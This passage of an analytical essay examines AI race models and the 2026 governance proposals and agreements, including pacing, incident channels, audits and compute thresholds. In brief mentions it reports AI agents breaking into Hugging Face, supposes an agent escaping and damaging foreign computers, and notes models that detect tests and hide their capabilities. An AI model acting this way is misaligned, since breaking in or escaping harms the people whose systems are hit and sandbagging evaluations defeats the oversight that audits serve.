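With *r* = 0.10, *α* − *β* = 0.06 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth more than racing if the hazard is above 3% a year. Pacing is worth about 14.3 to each firm, while racing is worth 16.7 if the hazard is 2% and 12.5 if it is 4%. The discount rate doesn't affect the cutoff in this simple case, but if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, more patient firms are more willing to pace.

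A firm may prefer that both firms pace but still race if it expects its rival to race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also ask when racing and pacing are equilibria. They focus on strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and find two cutoffs. The lower is again (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and the upper is (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.10, *β* is 0.04 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 3% and 5%.

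| Hazard in the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% a year | Yes | No |
| 3–5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

The cutoffs differ because slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. A leader that slows from full speed to *g* gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the leader gets back (1 − *g*)*β*, because the rival takes less of its business. At a hazard between 3% and 5%, slowing down is worthwhile for the firms together but not for one alone, much as in an assurance game.

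When each firm can see the other's progress, pacing is an equilibrium whenever both prefer it, because a firm that broke away would soon face a racing rival. If the risk of disaster is below 3% a year, they race because both expect to earn more that way, but they count only their own lost profits. A 2% yearly risk means an 18% chance of disaster within ten years, and most of the harm could fall on people outside the firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about some of this harm would find it easier to pace. A government would presumably care about the harm to its own people.

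Pacing starts with a concession by the leader, which slows down while the follower races to catch up. Both then advance only as fast as safety research does. If they are already above the threshold, they may have to pause first, during which they forgo growth and their existing models remain dangerous. In the example, at a hazard of 4%, two equally capable firms would pause for at most about two years, and would race instead if safety research needed longer to catch up. Rivals that delay an agreement may therefore lose the chance to make one.

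### Why hidden capabilities hurt

AI companies often have more capable systems in their laboratories than the ones they sell. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and keep it even if both race from then on.

In the example, the longest delay at which pacing can last depends heavily on the hazard:

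| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 3.2% a year | 1.5 years |
| 3.5% | 4 years |
| 4% | 9.3 years |
| 5% or more | Any delay |

These delays are long because the example describes a slow-moving industry. If the hazard, the discount rate and the effects of capability on profit were all ten times as large, each delay would be a tenth as long. The 1.5-year delay would be about two months.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. An unreleased model played the main part in the Hugging Face breach, so their assumption that a model creates no danger until the firm deploys it doesn't always hold. Early disclosure would then protect outsiders directly as well as help rivals trust each other.

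The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is, and they can't change how fast it rises. Real developers could move staff from capability research to safety research, which would reduce what they lose by slowing down. They could also disagree about whether a new AI system had crossed the threshold.

### Races with a finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can always respond to a rival that speeds up, because no firm ever wins the race outright. Most earlier models assume that the first to succeed gains a decisive advantage, so the loser has no later chance to retaliate.

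*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

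Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, information about capability can too. A team that knows it is weak cuts back on safety to improve its chances of winning. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong team cuts back if another is close behind.

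*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the earlier model, the state with the best score always wins. If luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners. It is then safer for both states' capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own, because states that know they are far apart in capability see little reason to compete hard.

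The missile race of the 1950s illustrates secrecy between rivals. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving it had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its research secret. This fits the theory, but the war would also explain the change.

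Emery-Xu and colleagues also find a form of free riding. In their basic model, only the winner's safety matters. In a second version, both states run dangerous tests during the race, so each state's caution partly protects its rival, and each is less cautious as a result. When neither state knows its capability, *e* is 0.9 and both states' safety counts equally, each chooses a safety level up to 45% lower than in the basic model. AI probably resembles the second version, since developers run many risky experiments before anyone wins.

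Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can be dangerous seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency. The difference is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival to decide how hard to compete but not to punish it later. Inspectors might provide some of the benefit of transparency and avoid the danger by confirming that each state is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable its models are.

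Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add a choice between deploying a technology now and waiting to understand it better. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a state that is behind will usually wait if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or has little chance of winning. A trailing state that is hostile and fairly capable may gamble on an unsafe system, but becomes more cautious if it catches up. Helping a rival catch up could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile and capable the rival is.

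They also find that safer technology can increase the total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In the two-state example, if racing carries a 12% risk, the states are in an assurance game and may both pace, which leaves no risk. If researchers reduce the risk of racing to 8%, the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma. Both states race, the world faces an 8% risk, and each state's expected payoff falls from 5 to 1. Even if the risk were cut to 1%, each state would get 4.5, still less than if both had paced. This is a reason to combine safety research with restraint, not to stop the research.

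These papers show which facts matter, but none estimates the probability of an AI disaster from data. One of the most important facts is whether a state could win the AI race and dominate the others permanently. If a lead of a few months would be enough, the threat of future retaliation loses most of its deterrent effect.

### What favours restraint, and what hinders it

Restraint, like shared safeguards, is more likely because only a few states can build the most advanced AI. A few states can watch one another more easily than many can, and a race between two teams is usually less dangerous than one between five. Each large power would also bear a large share of the harm from a catastrophe, which could justify an expensive slowdown.

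Competition for relative power may give rivals more to gain from slowing down together without giving them more reason to slow down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose *β* rises from 0.04 to 0.09, so that a firm loses nearly as much from its rival's progress as it gains from its own. The lower cutoff falls from 3% to 0.5%, because firms lose little from a joint slowdown that leaves their relative positions unchanged. The upper cutoff stays at 5%, because a firm loses as much as before by slowing down alone.

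A joint slowdown is harder to arrange when one state is ahead. Suppose that in the two-state example the leader would get 8 and the laggard 2 if both raced or both paced, and that either would still get 10 by racing alone. Suppose also that the risk is 12% whether one state races or both do. After accounting for the risk, racing alone is worth 4 to each state, which is less than the leader's 8 from joint pacing but more than the laggard's 2. The leader would therefore pace if the laggard did, but the laggard would race even if the leader paced. If the leader transferred between 2 and 4 to the laggard in return for pacing, both would do better under the agreement than by racing alone.

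The transfer can be technology instead of money. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races, considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The non-proliferation treaty offers a similar bargain. An AI leader might hesitate to share much, though, since knowledge from one area of AI could help its rival in another.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle to restraint on AI than Fudenberg and Koh's figures may suggest, because a state may be able to hide its progress for longer than a company that needs to sell its products. States have hidden weapons programmes from inspectors for years. Restraint is also harder when the danger level is unknown, as it was in the threshold experiments. AI developers don't know which advance would make a catastrophe likely, so each small step may look safe enough.

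Governments may also disagree about how large the risk is. Suppose one state puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, whether one of them races or both do. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer that both hold back, but it will race too if it expects the first to. Promises of restraint from the second state won't help, because the first isn't racing out of fear of its rival. Evidence that convinced the first state the risk was above 10% would help, as would a penalty large enough to deter it. In a game of chicken, a government can gain by appearing unconcerned about the risk, because its rival then expects it to race and may hold back.

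### The calls for pacing in September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could accelerate progress, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents behaving this way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

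Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. The evaluators would shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though at first only between companies that gave them access.

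Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Fudenberg and Koh also cite an open letter in which more than 1,300 people urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. This support suggests that at least some leading companies think they are in an assurance game, but a company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by carrying one out.

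Some critics of the proposal feared that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions ranging from calling the essay a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share offering to demanding a complete halt. Homeland Security News Wire, in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, doubts that companies will restrain themselves, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

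The suspicion about motives doesn't settle whether pacing would work. A company that profits from a slowdown has more reason to keep to it, just as countries with wind industries have more reason to cut emissions. But it also has reason to favour rules that keep out competitors, even if they don't make AI safer. The Boeing example is a stronger objection to voluntary promises than to inspected ones, since embedded evaluators are supposed to catch that kind of concealment.

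President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. If he believes this, he sees a large prize and a small risk, which are the conditions for a prisoners' dilemma. In that case, reassurance from Beijing would not be enough to change American policy.

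Beijing objected to the terms. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked the US government to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry criticised the essay, and the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But the newspaper also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so it objected without denying the danger.

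One strategic argument for the chip restrictions is that they extend how long a leader can slow down without losing its lead. If the leader is half a year of full-speed development ahead and slows to half speed, a rival racing at full speed catches up in one year. If restrictions hold the rival to three quarters of full speed, it needs two years. This would help answer what Amodei called his "toughest dilemma", what to do if China didn't slow down too.

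The same restrictions could make a joint agreement harder to reach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lets the follower catch up before both pace, whereas Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to win a mutual agreement. The threat could make racing less attractive to China, but China would also need to believe that the restrictions would ease if it agreed to pace.

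## Existing and proposed AI agreements, judged by the incentives they create

Governments have made only a few agreements about AI so far, but researchers have proposed others that would go much further. To judge whether an agreement would change what a state does, it helps to ask what the agreement requires that the state would not do anyway, what the state loses by staying out, whether other states can see a breach, and who pays.

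The table gives short answers for the main arrangements in place in late November 2026.

| Arrangement | What it asks for | What an outsider loses | Whether others can see a breach | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel on AI, Singapore Consensus | Experts' time | A say in the contents | There is nothing to breach | Mostly the sponsoring governments and the UN |
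| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Warnings to a rival about serious incidents | Direct warnings, but other states cannot join | Only if the incident comes out some other way | Each government, at little cost |
| Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI | A person involved in major military decisions | Nothing | Hardly ever | Nobody, though decisions may be slower |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside auditors at six American companies | Nothing | The auditors may | Presumably the companies |

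### Pooling what is known

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Contributors to the January 2025 edition came from 33 countries (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Later that year the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI. In the Singapore Consensus of 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of American and Chinese AI companies, agreed on a list of research priorities.

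Reports like these are single-best-effort goods. One government can pay for them and every state can read them, so free riding does little harm. They also require little of any state, which is partly why rivals are willing to take part.

They could still affect incentives by changing what governments believe. A state that races because it thinks the risk is small won't stop just because a rival promises to slow down, but a convincing report might persuade it that the risk is larger.

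Pouget and Dennis, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity. But it has not been enough by itself, since emissions have kept rising through decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Pouget and Dennis want the UN panel to cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks, so that more states take an interest. They also want it to involve policymakers, which might make governments more willing to accept the findings but would also give them a chance to soften them.

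### The US–China incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In September they announced that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, that another exchange would take place in November, and that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

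The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the US-China AI dialogue, which is part of the two countries' trade talks. They have held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Because the same officials negotiate trade, they can offer or withhold trade concessions, but a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

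Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons reaching non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in a speech on 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Each country would gain if the other became more careful in these areas.

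A government has its own reason to use the incident channel when a rival might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company and damages Chinese computers. Without a warning, there is a 10% chance that China retaliates, and retaliation would do the United States 50 units of harm. A warning cuts the chance to 2%, which reduces the expected harm by 4 units. If admitting the accident does the United States 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and revealed secrets, it sends the warning.

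Now suppose China probably won't notice the damage or trace it, so the chance of retaliation is only 1% without a warning and zero with one. The warning is then worth 0.5, so the United States keeps quiet. The channel is therefore most useful for accidents the other country would discover anyway, and less useful for hidden ones, where an early warning might help that country most.

The agreement is also vague about what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House's summary doesn't define the term, although the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each country would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China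 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither country had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

If a rule about when to warn a rival is vague, a government can decide that an embarrassing accident falls outside it, and the rival can't prove otherwise. The two governments could instead list events that always require a warning, such as an AI agent entering the other government's systems. Because a government can only pass on what it knows, both would also need to make their own companies report more quickly than OpenAI reported the Medicare breach.

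Regular contact may be worth having even without firm rules. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should get used to talking before an emergency. But talks probably have the same limits as the pledges in the threshold experiments. Those pledges helped players coordinate but did little to stop free riding.

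The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

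### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", without mentioning military decisions.

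Xi and Joe Biden reached a narrower but clearer agreement earlier, in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written summaries of the meeting.

Keeping people in charge of military decisions is a mutual-restraint good. States give up little by doing so in peacetime, because no leader wants a machine to start a war. They are tempted to break the rule during a war, when the side that reacts faster may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. The United States is expanding its own autonomous forces and announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

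A breach would be very hard to detect. A state under attack can see the missiles but not whether a person or a program chose the targets. Even an inspector in the command room might not know whether an officer had thought about the program's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the limits are clear.

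TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A rule that a person must authorise every nuclear launch would be easier to define than one covering all major operations. Compliance with either rule would be hard to verify, so its effect would depend mostly on each military's fear of losing control.

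### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

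A company that refused to sign would have lost little except the president's goodwill, and one that breaks its promise faces no set penalty. Perfect compliance may only mean that the accord required little beyond what the companies were already doing, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about treaties.

If the auditors reported on unreleased systems and rivals trusted them, they could still provide some of the transparency that makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But auditors have reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them, and nobody in China has reason to trust an auditor who answers only to an American company.

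### A treaty with a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a binding "conditional AI safety treaty". It would set a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer seeking to exceed it would have to accept audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

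This would require much more of a state than the existing arrangements do. A leading state would have to let foreigners delay a project it considers vital to its security. In an assurance game, audits of its rival might reassure it enough to accept this, but in a prisoners' dilemma it would also need to lose something by refusing.

In a 2023 proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, Trager and others suggest a way to impose that loss. A new organisation would certify states that enforce international safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders worked similarly.

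Suppose certification would cost a leading AI state 20, and its companies earn 30 from sales abroad. If certified states make up half of the foreign market, staying out would lose the leader only 15 in sales, so it refuses. The tipping point comes when certified states make up two thirds of the market, because the lost sales then equal the cost of certification.

But the countries that enforced this ban would lose access to the leader's models. Importers of CFCs could eventually switch to substitutes, but countries that depend on American AI may have nothing as good to replace it, so their threat to cut off trade with the United States would not be very believable. A joint threat from the United States and China against a third country would be believable. An AI trade ban would therefore probably work better after the two leading states had agreed than as a way to make them agree.

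Other proposals would move the most dangerous work to an international laboratory whose members would share the results. This would reduce what a state can win by racing, but a state that is ahead may object to sharing equally. Suppose that, before counting the risk of catastrophe, it expects a benefit of 8 from a race and 5 from a joint laboratory. If it would lose 50 in a catastrophe, it should accept only if the laboratory lowers the risk by more than 6 percentage points.

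A framework convention would require less of states at first. They would agree on broad aims, then negotiate specific duties in later protocols, as they did for climate change. The Kyoto Protocol shows that states can agree on the aims and still not carry out the later duties. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend naming the planned protocols and their deadlines at the start, and offering members market access and a share of the benefits of AI.

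The 2026 calls for pacing would give China different incentives. Amodei's evaluators could detect many breaches, but he wants chip restrictions whether or not China agrees to slow down. Salib would threaten China with trade restrictions if it refused, which would give it more reason to agree.

### What inspectors can check

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to verify. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Computing power can therefore serve as an "initial filter" for finding models that need closer inspection, to use Heim and Koessler's term (cited in Scholefield and colleagues).

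How easily inspectors could detect a violation depends on where a treaty sets its threshold. The table's last column assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading 2023 chip achieves in training.

| Proposal or law | Threshold (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10²¹ | 1 |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | 100 |
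| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| PauseAI's proposal; the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would be very hard to hide, but a hundred chips would fit in one room. Enforcing a treaty with a threshold of 10²³ training operations would therefore require tracking individual chips after their sale. A low threshold covers a larger number of dangerous models but is much harder to enforce.

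Better training methods also make any fixed threshold less useful. If they halve the computing power needed to train a given model every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips now will take 1,000 in a little over three years. Miotti and Wasil want states to review the threshold every year, and Heim and Koessler want reviews every couple of months. Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training, and researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count the computing power this takes.

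Even if inspectors know how much computing power a developer used, they may not know whether the model is safe. A small change in the wording of a safety test can change the result considerably. Some models may also detect when they are being tested and not show their full capabilities. The UK's AI safety institute says such tests cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

Results can also be hard to interpret. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti, another researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommends tests that would convince governments, such as a trial of whether people without training could make a weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. While the science remains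 uncertain, Righetti's approach would let more projects continue than Miotti and Wasil's, so the choice between them determines much of what a state gives up by joining a treaty.

States would also have to trust each other's auditors. A thorough audit may need access to a model's weights, which a government will be reluctant to give to foreigners. Scholefield and colleagues expect that national institutes might be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries, and would have to accept one another's results. The United States would then depend on a Chinese institute to judge Chinese models. Ports inspect foreign ships, but similar foreign inspections of data centres would expose far more secrets.

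### Chips as a reward for restraint

Access to advanced chips seems like a natural inducement for a treaty, because the chips are valuable and the United States can refuse to sell them to one state while still selling them to others. Withholding them would be a form of club reciprocity, which hurts only the country that breaks an agreement.

But access affects behaviour only if it depends on behaviour. Let *V* be what access is worth to China, *m* the chance that China gets it by pacing, and *n* the chance that it gets it while racing. The inducement to pace is

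*V*(*m* − *n*).

In the earlier example with a 5% risk, a state gained 2.5 by racing if its rival paced. Suppose chip access is worth 6.

| Chance of access if China paces | Chance of access if it races | Inducement to pace | Enough if the United States paces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 4.8 | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | 1.2 | No |
| 90% | 80% | 0.6 | No |

China has reason to see the present controls much as the second row describes. Bessent told Congress in September that restricting access to chips was important and cited the American lead in the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent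 Says* reports that the Treasury, whose head leads the AI dialogue, helped write the new rule. If the United States wants to stay ahead whatever China does, China can't expect to get many more chips by showing restraint.

This is the strongest argument against using chips as a reward, but it applies more to current policy than to chips themselves. The United States could state which controls it would lift and what China would have to do first. China might still doubt the promise because of what happened with Iran. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits.

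The American government would also have to want the exchange. Giving China chips in exchange for pacing would make it a stronger competitor if it later decided to race. Renting out computing power would be safer than selling chips, because the provider can see how much a customer uses and cut off access after a violation, whereas a country keeps the chips it has bought. The November rule restricts remote access as well as sales, so it removes what may be the better reward.

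Access may also be worth less to China than it once was. The best chip it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Weak demand may mean China values independence more than the H200, in which case a better chip might still tempt it. But the longer the controls last, the more reason China has to develop substitutes. Smuggling would also weaken the incentive, because a state that can get chips illegally loses less when it can't buy them legally. Mint reports that American authorities are investigating one possible case.

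Tariff cuts would avoid some of these problems, because the United States doesn't need tariffs to keep its lead in AI. In September the United States and China agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They could tie later cuts to progress on AI cooperation. But lowering tariffs on that much trade by ten percentage points would save only about $3 billion a year, which is too little to buy restraint from a government that thinks trillions are at stake, as Trump apparently does.

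### States outside the race

Most countries are not trying to build the most advanced AI, so a treaty would not require them to give up a lead. They matter because they could host data centres or attract developers who want to avoid the rules. As with flags of convenience in shipping, the treaty's members would have to offer these countries something for following the rules, or make lax regulation less profitable.

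Access to AI models might be a better benefit to offer these countries than access to chips. A member state can let a hospital in another country use a model without handing over the weights, and can end the service if that country's government breaks the treaty. This resembles the offer of civil nuclear technology in the non-proliferation treaty. It also has the same weakness, because a country that could build its own model might not need the offer.

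Scholefield and colleagues note that some proposals start with a treaty between two states because this may be easier to achieve soon, and that PauseAI puts the United States and China first. A minimum participation clause could protect either state from having to slow down alone, but in a prisoners' dilemma each would still need to know that the other would detect and punish a violation.

Naming both states in the clause would let either one block the treaty indefinitely, as a few countries have done with the test ban. The treaty could instead require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's advanced computing power. If two states held 60% and 25%, for example, any requirement above 75% would need both of them. But if the second state's share fell to 10%, the others could go ahead without it, and if a third state built enough data centres, its ratification would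 be needed too.
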